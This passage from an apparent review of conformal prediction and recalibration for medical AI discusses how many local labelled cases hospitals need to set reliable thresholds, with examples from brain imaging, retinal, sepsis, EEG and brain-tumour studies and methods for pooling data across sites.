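| 22 other sites, 3.0 tesla | 99% | 20 | 1% | 8.1% | 1.3% (joint model) |

*Median share of healthy people outside the interval.*

Harmonisation, the usual remedy in brain imaging, adjusts the measurements instead of the interval. It shifts and rescales them until different scanners agree in mean and variance, after allowing for age and sex. The table gives the results for ComBatLS, the better of the two versions that Chen and colleagues tried. When the reference scans came from the same study at 1.5 tesla, the false-positive rate of the 99% interval was 3.4% with ComBatLS, the same as with no adjustment. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the interval depends on the extremes of the distribution, which can differ between scanners even when the means and variances agree. Harmonisation also needed many reference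 scans to work well, whereas ReForm did equally well with 50.

Local calibration did clearly worse than the alternatives in one comparison. In the third experiment, the curves came from about 2,800 healthy people at 22 sites. The unadjusted 99% interval was nearly right, with 1.1% of healthy people outside it. Calibrating it on 20 local scans raised the false-positive rate to 8.1%. A joint model, fitted to the scans from all the sites with an adjustment for each site, had a rate of 1.3% with the same 20 scans.

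The 99% interval failed because there were too few local scans. A finite 99% interval requires at least 199, because with fewer the rule requires a scan more extreme than any in the sample. ReForm instead uses the most extreme scan on each side, which gives up the guarantee. With 20 scans, a new healthy person has a 1 in 21 chance of being above the highest and the same chance of being below the lowest, or 9.5% in all. With 40 scans the total is 4.9%, and the rule uses the most extreme scans for the 95% interval too. The median false-positive rates for the two intervals were therefore almost the same, 4.2% and 4.0%, which is close to the 5% target for the 95% interval but about four times the 1% target for the 99% interval.

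Chen and colleagues suggest about 40 local scans for a 90% interval, 80 for a 95% interval and at least 120 for a 99% interval. They advise caution with the 99% interval because one unusual scan can move a whole curve. These are rules of thumb from one brain measurement in a handful of studies. The guarantee requires 199 scans for a 99% interval, not 120, although ReForm's median false-positive rate in the first experiment was 0.9% with 160 scans.

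They also applied the intervals from the third experiment to 199 people with Alzheimer's disease. The unadjusted 95% interval was too wide for the local scanner and flagged only 8.5% of them. ReForm used 200 local scans to narrow the interval, which then flagged 20.6%. Calibration gave the test the right false-positive rate, but it still missed about four in five patients and is not a good test for Alzheimer's disease, because entorhinal thickness overlaps heavily between sick and healthy people of the same age.

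In all these experiments, the calibration and test scans were drawn at random from the same collection, so they were exchangeable by design. The results therefore show how well the method works at a given sample size when exchangeability holds. A hospital that calibrates on this year's scans and uses the model on next year's patients can't be sure that it does.

### Retinal images: coverage restored, certainty lost

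The drawback of larger prediction sets is easiest to see in Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026), *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*. They trained several neural networks on cross-sectional images of the retina from one collection and tested them on others. They used Mondrian calibration, which computes a separate threshold for each diagnosis, with a target coverage of 95%.

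One network was trained on about 70% of the UCSD collection of roughly 84,000 images, then tested on images from Noor Eye Hospital in Tehran. There were three possible answers: abnormal blood-vessel growth, drusen (fatty deposits) and a normal retina. With thresholds from the source cohort, coverage was 75.4%. Calibrating on 10% of the hospital's patients raised it to 95.4%, but the share of images with a single answer fell from 94.8% to 20.7%, and the average set grew from 1.04 answers to 1.91.

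Most of the certainty lost in calibration was false. Before calibration, nearly every image got a single answer, and about a quarter of the sets missed the true diagnosis. The network was right about only 69.3% of the hospital's images, so no way of calibrating it could have given single answers for nearly all of them and still reached 95% coverage. A network that Chutani and Yalavarthy had trained to tolerate differences in image noise was right 74.2% of the time, and after calibration it gave a single answer for 30.2% of the images. A hospital that wants shorter sets would gain more from a better model than from a better threshold.

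Local calibration had little downside where the imported thresholds already worked. When the first network was moved from the UCSD collection to one from several scanner manufacturers, calibration raised coverage from 92.1% to 95.0% and reduced the share of single answers only from 95.0% to 91.4%. For a network of the same design moved in the opposite direction, coverage was 96.1% before calibration and 95.6% after, and the size of the sets hardly changed.

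Chutani and Yalavarthy call the 10% sample minimal, but it was probably around a thousand images, since the Tehran collection has about 10,900. Few clinics could label that many for one model. The Tehran and UCSD images came from the same make of scanner, so a hospital can't assume that an imported threshold is safe just because its equipment matches.

### Sepsis: valid sets from a model that barely predicts

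Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, tried to use gene activity in the blood to predict which patients with sepsis would die. They had four cohorts from separate studies, with 936 patients and 248 deaths in total. Each cohort in turn served as the new hospital, while the other three supplied the training and calibration cases.

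With a 90% target, a logistic regression on 7,660 individual genes averaged 56.4% coverage on the held-out cohorts. The same kind of model averaged 91.0% when its inputs were 50 pathway scores, each of which summarises a group of genes that work together. So calibration on outside data sometimes works, but a hospital cannot tell whether it works for its own patients until it has labelled some of them.

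Shukla and colleagues then compared thresholds computed cohort by cohort, thresholds from the pooled source cohorts, and thresholds from the held-out cohort itself. With the held-out cohort's own thresholds, coverage was close to 90% for both genes and pathways, which they take as evidence that the shift between cohorts had caused the failure. Theory supports that interpretation, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. They call this last comparison a diagnostic and do not report separating its calibration patients from its test patients. If the same patients served as both, coverage near 90% would follow almost automatically.

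The models also predicted barely better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A model with no information could reach 90% coverage by listing "survives" for every patient, which is correct for 73.5% of them, and adding "dies" for 62% at random. A slightly better model must still list both outcomes for a large share of patients to reach that coverage, and a doctor learns nothing from a set that contains both.

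### Personalised calibration of brain-wave recordings

*Neighbourhood* conformal prediction replaces the single threshold for everyone with a separate one for each new case, computed from the calibration cases that most resemble it, with more weight on the closest ones. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The task was to sort short stretches of recording into six types of event, some of them signs of epilepsy.

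When Chatterjee and colleagues divided all the recordings at random, personalised calibration had 87% coverage against a target of 80%, while ordinary conformal prediction had 53%. The average set grew only from 0.90 answers to 1.22. These figures are hard to accept because a random division makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so ordinary conformal prediction should also have had about 80% coverage. They do not explain the 27-point shortfall, and the size of the improvement means little until someone does.

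They also ran a more realistic test on recordings from patients who were not in the calibration set. Every method, including the personalised one, fell well short of the target on this task. A likely reason for the difference is that a random split can put one patient's recordings in both the calibration and test sets. A test recording's nearest neighbours may then come from the same person, which can't happen with a new patient.

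The size of a local calibration set should be measured in patients, not recordings. A thousand EEG segments from 20 people provide a lot of information about those people but much less about a new patient. The set needs enough separate patients, none of whom were in the model's training data.

### Correcting the probabilities

A hospital that acts on predicted risks, for example by treating everyone above 20%, needs to correct the probabilities themselves. Most corrections work on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If p is the model's predicted risk and q the corrected one, the standard formula is

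log[q / (1−q)] = a + b × log[p / (1−p)].

The analyst chooses the intercept a and the slope b so that the corrected risks fit the outcomes in the local calibration set as closely as possible.

The smallest correction updates only the intercept and fixes b at 1. This multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, chosen so that the average predicted risk equals the local event rate. This correction is right when only prevalence has changed. In the earlier example, prevalence fell from 30% to 10% and the factor was about 0.26 (an intercept of −1.35). Since the analyst estimates only one number, a modest sample can be enough.

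Updating the slope as well changes how far apart the predictions are. With a slope of 0.5 and no change in intercept, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes 25%. Models that fitted their training data too closely usually need a slope below 1, because their predictions are too extreme for new patients.

The slope can also be above 1. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports on models trained on 330 people, 50.6% of whom developed Alzheimer's disease, and tested on 411 people who joined the same research programme later, 17.8% of whom did. The models still ranked people well, with AUROCs of about 0.87, but the calibration slope was 2.06. By the usual convention, this means the predictions were too moderate, although the study calls them overconfident. When the predicted odds doubled, the real odds rose about fourfold.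 Correcting for overconfidence by pulling the predictions towards the middle would therefore have made them worse.

Platt scaling applies the same two-parameter curve to a model's raw score instead of the log-odds. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are not probabilities. When the raw score is already a log-odds, as in logistic regression, Platt scaling is the same as updating the intercept and slope.

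Isotonic regression needs no such formula. It sorts the calibration patients by predicted risk. Wherever the observed event rate falls as predicted risk rises, it merges the neighbouring patients and gives them their average rate, repeating this until the rates never decrease. For example, if four groups of equal size have event rates of 5%, 12%, 9% and 30%, the middle two merge, and the corrected risks are 5%, 10.5%, 10.5% and 30%. In small samples, this method follows chance patterns. If none of the ten patients with the lowest predictions had the event, all ten get an implausible corrected risk of exactly zero.

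Every correction method needs local outcomes. A correction based on Indian patients did not fix Eniolade's kidney models in Boston. A correction also cannot supply information that the model lacks. With a calibration slope of 0.08, as in the Ghanaian study of perinatal death, the corrected model would give nearly every woman a risk close to the average.

Some hospitals will want both corrected probabilities and prediction sets from the same local cases. If the outcome is yes-or-no and each answer has its own threshold, an intercept-and-slope correction with a positive slope doesn't change the sets, because it keeps the patients in the same order. In other cases the correction can change which answers pass the threshold, so the hospital should fit it on different patients from those used to set the threshold.

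### Tuning the model on the calibration cases

A hospital is more tempted to use its local cases twice when the model is poor. It could improve the model's accuracy by retraining part of it on 100 labelled images, then compute a threshold from the same images. The prediction sets would be smaller, but they would miss the true answer too often.

In an extreme case, the retrained model memorises the calibration images and gives each one's true diagnosis a probability of at least 99%. All the scores are then 0.01 or lower, so the threshold is too, and a new patient's set contains only diagnoses to which the model gives at least 99%. For a harder image, for which no diagnosis reaches 99%, the set is empty. Milder retraining has the same effect to a smaller degree. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2025), in their slides for *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*,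 explain that retraining on the calibration cases breaks the guarantee because swapping one of them with the new case would change the retrained model, so the scores are no longer exchangeable.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify a new image by comparing it with a written description of each diagnosis. Each of the nine tasks had between 4 and 19 possible answers. Retraining a light final layer on 16 labelled images per diagnosis raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points, but when they computed the threshold from those same images, coverage fell below the target.

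The simple repair is to retrain on some of the local cases and calibrate on the rest. The guarantee then holds, because the calibration cases had no part in the training, but each step has fewer cases to work with. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a way to use all the cases for both. It adapts the original, full version of conformal prediction and works as follows for each new image:

1. Pick a candidate diagnosis and add the new image to the labelled local cases as if that diagnosis were correct.
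2. Refit the final layer on all of them, including the new image.
3. Compute the score of every case with the refitted model.
4. Keep the candidate if the new image's score is within the usual threshold.
5. Repeat with the next candidate.

When the method tries the candidate that is the true diagnosis, it treats the new image exactly as it treats the local cases, so swapping the image with any of them leaves the refitted model unchanged. This makes the scores exchangeable again, and the guarantee holds, provided the refitting doesn't depend on the order of the cases. The prediction sets were nearly 27% smaller than those from the original models with ordinary calibration, and average coverage stayed at about the target.

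This method takes a lot of computing because the model must be refitted for every candidate diagnosis of every new image. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues sped it up by building each diagnosis's classifier directly from the labelled images and the text description, instead of training it gradually. On a skin-tissue dataset of 30,000 images and 16 classes, this took about 15 minutes instead of 23 hours.

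Coverage still missed the target on some datasets, as it did with ordinary calibration. The labelled sets contained equal numbers of images for each diagnosis, as is common in this field, but the test sets were often far from balanced. This is a label shift between calibration and deployment. A hospital would create a similar shift if it collected 16 examples of every disease regardless of how common each was. A random sample of its patients would contain fewer examples of rare diseases but would better meet the guarantee's assumptions.

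The nine-task study that found sets of four answers offers another way around the problem, which is to adjust the model on the calibration and test images together, without using any individual image's label, so that both groups get the same treatment. Accuracy rose from 50.1% to 55.2%, the average set shrank from 4.0 answers to 3.3, and coverage was 89.8%. A conference reviewer objected that in a clinic the test images arrive one at a time. The researchers replied that the method also worked on batches as small as 64 images, but a clinic that sees a few patients a day would need weeks to collect that many.

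## How many local cases are enough?

For a 90% coverage target, a clinic can compute a threshold from as few as nine labelled patients, but it needs a hundred or more to rely on coverage being close to 90%. Reliable coverage for a rare disease, or accurate risk estimates for a rare event, depends on how many of the clinic's labelled patients had that disease or event.

### The smallest usable set

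The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, which exists only if the rank is no higher than n. This means that (n+1)(1−α) can be at most n, which rearranges to

n ≥ (1−α)/α.

A 90% target therefore requires at least 9 cases, a 95% target 19 and a 99% target 99. With fewer cases, every prediction set contains every possible answer.

With the minimum number of cases, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, so one patient determines it. If the dermatology clinic calibrated on nine patients and a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis for one of them, that patient's score might be 0.99, and the clinic would keep every diagnosis the model gave a probability of at least 1%. If all nine were easy cases, the threshold would be too strict and the sets would miss the correct diagnosis too often.

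### How far coverage can stray from the target

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the 90% guarantee applies to a predictor before it is calibrated. Once the clinic has set its threshold, the predictor's calibration-conditional coverage is fixed, but the clinic doesn't know its value.

The distribution of that number has an exact formula if the scores are continuous and the calibration cases are independent draws from the population of future patients. Replace each calibration score with the share of future patients whose score would be lower. A patient is equally likely to fall anywhere in the population's ranking, so these shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or disease. The coverage of a threshold is the share at its rank, k. Calibration-conditional coverage therefore behaves like the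 kth smallest of n such random numbers, which has the distribution

Beta(k, n+1−k).

Its average is k/(n+1), the familiar marginal coverage. The table gives its spread for a 90% target.

| Local cases | Rank of threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | One calibration set in 20 has coverage below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.3 points | 20% | 74% |
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 20% | 77% |
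| 50 | 46 | 4.1 points | 11% | 83% |
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 points | 6% | 85% |
| 200 | 181 | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% | 88% |

With 19 patients, the dermatology clinic has a one in five chance that its "90%" sets contain the right diagnosis less than 85% of the time. Going from 10 patients to 19 doesn't reduce that chance, because the rounding in the formula gives 10 patients a slightly higher average coverage (90.9% instead of 90%). After that, adding cases steadily narrows the spread in coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance as about α(1−α)/(n+2), so halving the spread takes roughly four times as many cases. They also prove that tied scores can't make low coverage more likely than the Beta distribution implies.

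Published advice varies widely, mostly because people tolerate different amounts of error. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier advice to use at least several hundred. Chen and colleagues suggested 40 scans for a 90% brain-scan interval, which is at the low end.

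Choosing first how far coverage may be from the target is more useful. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) tabulates the number of cases needed to keep coverage within a chosen distance. For a 90% target, keeping coverage within five percentage points takes 90 cases for a 90% probability of success and 227 for a 99% probability. Keeping it within one point with 90% probability takes 2,429 cases.

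With a 95% target, a tolerance of one point is more sensible than five, and it takes 1,270 cases. The same table lists only 22 cases for a five-point tolerance, but falling five points short means missing 10% of diagnoses, twice the error rate the clinic asked for.

A small check on new patients is also an unreliable way to detect a bad threshold. Suppose a clinic calibrates on 50 patients and then counts how often the prediction sets are right for the next 50. The observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, since chance affects both groups. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) recommends the exact binomial interval for such checks. If the sets are right for 42 of the 50 patients (84%), that interval runs from about 71% to 93%, so the clinic would learn very little about whether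 its threshold was bad.

These figures assume that the cases are independent and that future patients come from the same population. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that coverage may not follow the Beta distribution when either assumption fails. If a clinic has 200 photographs of 20 patients, the row for 19 cases is a safer guide than the row for 200, because photographs of the same patient are not independent.

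### Does the guarantee mislead clinics?

With ten cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is therefore below 85% only if all ten patients come from the lowest-scoring 85% of the population, which has a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or 19.7%.

Kladny and colleagues found almost exactly this on real images. They used a public collection of 100,000 small image patches of stained colon tissue, each showing one of nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 patches, divided part of the rest into many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 patches, and used the remainder to measure the coverage each set produced.

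Average coverage was above the 90% target at every calibration set size shown, as expected from the theory. But 19% of the ten-patch calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, and this stopped happening only when the sets had 200 patches.

The close match with 19.7% also means that the result is not specific to colon tissue. Any model with continuous scores would have given about the same result, because the Beta distribution does not depend on the model. The experiment is most useful as a demonstration of this mathematical fact for people who might doubt it.

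Kladny and colleagues mainly object that people often advertise the guarantee as holding for a calibration set of any size. That is true only on average over many calibration sets, and a hospital that calibrates once and gets an unlucky threshold is stuck with it until somebody replaces it. They worry that advertising the guarantee this way will encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small, which could lead to missed diagnoses and, after repeated failures, less trust in medical AI generally.

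We can infer only a little about a single calibration set from the marginal guarantee. If the average error rate is at most 10%, then at most half of all calibration sets can have an error rate of 20% or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 10%. A hospital would not find that very reassuring. The Beta distribution gives a much better answer (11% of sets, with ten calibration cases), but that answer depends on the sample size, which Kladny and colleagues want people to pay attention to.

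The warning seems right, although specialists have long known about the problem. Vovk (2012) worked out what happens with one fixed calibration set in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Angelopoulos and Bates explain in their tutorial that coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Kladny and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that guarantees for a single calibration set become practically meaningful only when the set is very large. With 200 cases, a hospital can be 98.5% sure of at least 85% coverage. Finding 200 labelled patients may be hard, especially for a small clinic, but many hospitals could do it for a common condition.

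### Guarantees for the calibration set actually drawn

A hospital can also ask for a stronger guarantee. Instead of 90% coverage on average, it can require that coverage be at least 90% with, say, 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set:

P(coverage of the threshold ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky draw, here 5%. Kladny and colleagues say that their objections do not generally apply to methods with guarantees of this kind.

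Vovk showed that ordinary split conformal prediction can provide it with a stricter choice of rank. Suppose a hospital has 100 labelled patients. The ordinary rule takes the 91st smallest score, and coverage then falls below 90% for a little under half of all calibration sets. The hospital wants to cut that to 5%, so it looks for a higher rank, as follows:

1. Imagine a threshold with exactly 90% coverage. Each of the 100 calibration patients has a 10% chance of scoring above it.
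2. The hospital's own threshold is too low if it lies below this imaginary one. With the score at rank k, this happens when at most 100 − k patients score above the imaginary threshold.
3. The binomial distribution gives the probability that at most five patients do so as 5.8%, which is too high. For at most four it is 2.4%.
4. The hospital therefore takes the 96th smallest score.

The stricter rank makes the prediction sets larger. The ordinary rule also uses the 96th smallest score for a 95% target, so the hospital gains confidence in 90% coverage by accepting sets of the size that normally go with 95%. If the errors in a numerical prediction follow a bell curve, the intervals become about 19% wider. In Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues' test on nine image-classification tasks, raising the target from 90% to 95% increased the average set from 4.0 answers to 4.8. For 1,000 patients, the stricter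 rank is the 916th instead of the 901st, which adds only about 1.5 percentage points of coverage.

The minimum number of cases also rises, from 9 to 29, because even with the largest score as the threshold, 0.9 to the power n must be at most 5%, where n is the number of cases. For a 95% coverage target the minimum is 59, and for 99% it is 299. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, but it is crude for small samples and would require about 150 cases before the hospital could promise 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

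Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues derive the same kind of rule in engineering, to get reliable error limits for models that stand in for slow physical simulations. They point out that a user who finds the sets too large can accept a lower minimum coverage or less confidence. A hospital with 100 patients might well prefer this, because the ordinary 91st score already gives about 94% confidence that coverage is at least 85%, without making the sets any larger.

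Two related methods extend the idea from coverage to other kinds of error. Risk-controlling prediction sets, introduced by Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, limit the average loss, which weights mistakes by how serious they are. In their example of brain scans, leaving a stroke out of the set counts 1,000 times as much as leaving out a normal result. The method uses the calibration cases to compute an upper confidence limit on the average loss at each threshold, from strict to lenient. It then picks the strictest threshold, which gives the smallest sets, such that the limit is below the hospital's maximum at that threshold and every more lenient one. Bates and colleagues note that, like split conformal prediction, the method works for an imported model.

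One suggested range is 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases. About 1,000 are enough to keep the average loss to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a limit of 0.001 takes about 10,000. At these sizes, the confidence limit comes within about 10% of the true average loss, so the prediction sets are not much larger than they need to be. The guarantee also holds with fewer cases.

The other method, learn-then-test, is for errors that don't always shrink as the threshold becomes more lenient. Suppose the dermatology clinic lets the model name a diagnosis only when its top probability exceeds a cut-off, and sends all other patients to a dermatologist. The clinic wants at most 10% of the named diagnoses to be wrong. Raising the cut-off usually lowers this error rate, but not always, because it also changes which patients get an answer.

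For each possible cut-off, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the cut-off is unsafe, meaning that its error rate exceeds 10%. The clinic rejects that hypothesis only if its calibration patients show so few errors that an unsafe cut-off would be very unlikely to produce them. It can then choose any cut-off that passes. Each extra test adds another chance for an unsafe cut-off to pass by luck, so the clinic must make the tests stricter or fix their order in advance.

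With small samples, every cut-off may fail. If the model names a diagnosis for 40 calibration patients and all 40 are right, an unsafe cut-off would do as well at most 1.5% of the time, which is low enough to pass a single test at 95% confidence. One error among the 40 raises the figure to 8%, and the cut-off fails. If the clinic tries ten cut-offs and divides its 5% allowance equally among them, the figure for each must be 0.5% or lower. That would take 51 correct answers out of 51, so 40 out of 40 is not enough. The worked examples in *Learn then Test* use between about 3,900 and 8,000 calibration cases.

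A hospital that can't accept larger sets or label more cases may still have plenty of unlabelled ones. Zhou and colleagues propose computing the score of the model's top answer for each unlabelled image. When the top answer is wrong, its score is lower than the true answer's, so these scores are too low on average. To correct each one, they find the labelled image whose top answer has the most similar score, and add the difference between that image's true-answer and top-answer scores. They then set the threshold using the labelled and corrected unlabelled scores together.

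With 20 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images from a standard collection of everyday photographs, this method cut the average distance between actual and target coverage by up to 77%. But it gives up the exact guarantee, because coverage now depends on how well the estimated scores match the true ones. All the information about the model's mistakes still comes from the 20 labelled images. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three collections of ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how well it would work on medical images.

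### Correcting predicted risks

When a hospital wants to correct the predicted risks themselves, the number of events matters more than the number of patients. An event is an occurrence of the outcome the model predicts, such as a death or a complication.

If the hospital updates only the intercept, and all patients have roughly the same risk p, the standard error of the intercept is about

1/√(n × p × (1−p)).

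When the event is rare, n × p × (1−p) is close to n × p, the number of events. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, 10 of whom had the event. The standard error is 0.33, so the 95% interval for the average risk runs from about 5.5% to 17.6%. With 1,000 patients and 100 events, the interval narrows to between 8.3% and 12.0%. With 1,000 patients but only 10 events, the relative uncertainty would be about the same as with 100 patients and 10 events. When risks vary between patients, as they do for any useful model, the uncertainty is somewhat greater.

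Updating the slope as well takes more data. If the predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1, the slope's standard error is similar to the intercept's, so with 10 events the estimate could easily be 0.4 or 1.6 when the true slope is 1. Applying either correction would make good predictions worse. With 100 events, the estimate would usually be between 0.8 and 1.2.

Statisticians who work on clinical prediction models commonly recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to check calibration at a new site, and about 200 of each to draw a flexible calibration curve. These rules of thumb are for checking a model, but correcting one requires much the same estimates. About 200 of each is also a reasonable guide for isotonic regression, which fits a curve of unknown shape too. With fewer than 100 events, it is usually safer to update the intercept and leave the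 slope alone. With only a handful of events, the hospital may do better to keep the original risks unless they are obviously wrong.

### Why rare outcomes set the limit

Ordinary conformal prediction counts every labelled patient equally, whatever the diagnosis. A general clinic where 1% of lesions are melanomas could therefore get overall coverage close to 90% from 200 patients. But only about two of them would have melanoma, so the clinic would learn almost nothing about how often the prediction sets include melanoma when it is present.

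The clinic can fix this with Mondrian calibration, which gives each diagnosis its own threshold. The minimum sample size then applies to each diagnosis separately. With fewer than nine melanomas, a 90% target would put melanoma in every patient's set. The clinic would need 900 patients to expect nine melanomas, and more than 1,400 to be 95% sure of at least nine. Even with nine, its coverage for melanoma would vary as much as overall coverage does when calibrated on nine patients.

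Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 cases. For a condition with 1% prevalence, that takes about 10,000 patients. Having many categories also raises the total, even when none is especially rare. Zhou and colleagues point out that 100 cases for each of 1,000 categories comes to 100,000 labelled examples.

However, the clinic could take every confirmed melanoma from its archive and a much smaller sample of ordinary moles, instead of waiting for melanomas to arrive at random. This works if it sets a separate threshold for each diagnosis, because the melanomas in the calibration set then only have to resemble future melanomas, and their share of the set doesn't matter. The clinic could not use such a sample directly to correct predicted risks or to set a single threshold for everyone, because melanoma would be far too common in it.

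Archives help only if the hospital has seen enough cases. Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients a month for a condition and 2% of them have a serious complication. It sees one complication a month on average, so it would take more than eight years to collect 100. By then the oldest cases might no longer resemble current patients, which is one reason to consider using data from other sites.

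## Can a site with few labelled cases borrow data from elsewhere?

A hospital with few labelled cases can also calibrate on cases from other hospitals. A threshold set on only a few local cases depends heavily on which cases happen to be included. Pooling thousands of cases from several hospitals nearly removes this variation, but the threshold may then be consistently too strict or too lenient for the hospital's own patients, because many of the cases come from other populations.

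Whether a hospital should pool its data with other sites' depends on how unusual it is and how many cases it has. Suppose a threshold from 1,000 pooled cases would give the dermatology clinic 86% coverage instead of 90%, an error of about four percentage points. The coverage of a local threshold has a standard deviation of 6.5 points with 19 cases, 4.1 with 50 and 2.1 with 200. The clinic would therefore do better to pool with 19 cases and to calibrate locally with 200, while with 50 the two options are about equally good. But 19 cases are too few to tell whether the pooled threshold gives 86% coverage or 90%.

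Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026) show both errors in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*. They used nine non-medical datasets, each divided among 11 sites with different mixes of inputs and 100 calibration cases per site. Local calibration missed the 90% coverage target by about 2.6 percentage points on average on every dataset. Combining the sites' thresholds without allowing for their differences reduced the error to 1.4 points on a protein dataset, but raised it to 5.8 points on a dataset about concrete, where average coverage was 84%.

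### Sharing summaries instead of records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling patient records. In federated calibration, each hospital applies the same model to its own labelled patients and sends only a summary of their nonconformity scores to a central server, which computes the threshold.

The summary can be a single number. In *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023), each hospital sends one quantile of its scores, and the server takes a quantile of those quantiles. But this method assumes that all the hospitals have the same distribution of patients, and it is the method that failed on the concrete data.

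Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, allow the hospitals to differ. Each hospital sends a compressed description of its score distribution to the server, which uses these descriptions to approximate the threshold for the pooled scores. The method assumes partial exchangeability, meaning that a future patient comes from one of the participating hospitals and is exchangeable with that hospital's calibration patients. The probability that the patient comes from a given hospital must be proportional to n + 1, where n is that hospital's number of calibration patients.

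For N calibration patients at K hospitals, the server takes the score at rank ⌈(N+K)(1−α)⌉. The formula adds K to N instead of 1 because the new patient could be ranked among the patients of any of the K hospitals. Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most K/(N+K) higher. With 20 hospitals and 50 patients at each, a 90% target requires the 918th smallest score, whereas adding 1 would give the 901st, and coverage is between 90% and 92%. For this target, the hospitals need an average of at least nine patients each, so a hospital with only three could still take part.

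This guarantee applies to the mixture of hospitals, not to each one. Suppose a large hospital contributes 900 patients and a small one 100. If coverage is 92% at the large hospital and 72% at the small one, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds, but the small hospital might reasonably decline to take part because its own coverage is much lower.

### Twenty hospitals and one threshold

Shahid (2026), in *When Average Calibration Fails*, measured how unevenly a pooled threshold works on 1,251 real magnetic resonance scans of brain tumours from 23 institutions. Shahid excluded three institutions with fewer than six patients and split the patients at each of the other 20 equally into calibration and test sets. The calibration sets had between 3 and 255 patients. The results are averages over three random splits.

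The model gives each small cube of the scan a probability of being tumour. The prediction set is all the cubes whose probability is above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off makes the set larger. The miss rate is the share of the real tumour outside the set, and the target was an average miss rate of at most 10%.

Shahid used conformal risk control, which extends split conformal prediction from coverage to an average loss such as this miss rate. It chooses the smallest region for which

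average miss rate on the calibration patients + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 10%.

The added term protects against a calibration set on which the error is low by chance. With eight patients, this term alone is 11%, so the method has to mark the whole scan as tumour. The method therefore needs at least nine patients, the same minimum as for a 90% coverage target.

| Calibration method | Hospitals above 10%, out of 20 | Miss rate at the worst hospital | Region size ÷ tumour size |
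|---|---|---|---|
| All patients pooled | 8.0 | 17.8% | 1.5 |
| Each hospital alone | 1.3 | 11.1% | 83.2 |
| Average of local cut-offs, weighted by patients | 8.3 | 18.6% | 1.4 |
| Average of local cut-offs, hospitals equal | 1.7 | 11.3% | 2.3 |
| Shrinkage, n₀ = 9 | 1.3 | 11.2% | 28.8 |
| Shrinkage, n₀ = 19 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 2.0 |

Pooling failed at eight hospitals even though the average looked fine. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since the smallest hospitals had only about three test patients each. But one of the failing hospitals had 382 patients, about 30% of the dataset, and its miss rate was 15.0%. With that many patients, the failure is unlikely to be due to chance or to the hospital having too little influence on the pooled cut-off. Its patients were probably harder for the model.

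Local calibration nearly eliminated the failures, but the regions were useless at small hospitals, where they were often more than 100 times the size of the tumour.

Equal averaging looks like the best simple answer. Each hospital computes its own cut-off, shares only that number, and uses the unweighted average of all 20 cut-offs. Shahid concludes that pooling fails because it gives large hospitals more weight, not because hospitals share too little information.

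The argument for weighting hospitals equally is only partly convincing. Hospitals with fewer than nine calibration patients all send the most lenient cut-off possible because they have too little data, not because their patients are harder. Equal weighting gives these extreme values more influence than weighting by patient numbers would, which makes the common cut-off more lenient for everyone. If all 20 hospitals had 60 patients each, the two averages would be identical and equal weighting would not help. A single cut-off also can't give the same miss rate at hospitals whose patients differ in difficulty, whatever the weights.

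### Shrinkage between local and pooled calibration

Shahid's own method gives each hospital a separate cut-off, based partly on its own patients and partly on everyone's. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an uncertain local estimate towards the overall average. Each hospital sends its average miss rate at 200 possible cut-offs. For each of them, the server computes

w × (hospital's miss rate) + (1 − w) × (pooled miss rate) + correction,

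where w = n/(n + n₀)

and n is the number of calibration patients at that hospital. The correction mixes the local and pooled safety terms in the same proportions: w/(n + 1) + (1 − w)/(N + 1). The hospital then uses the strictest cut-off at which the total is at most 10%.

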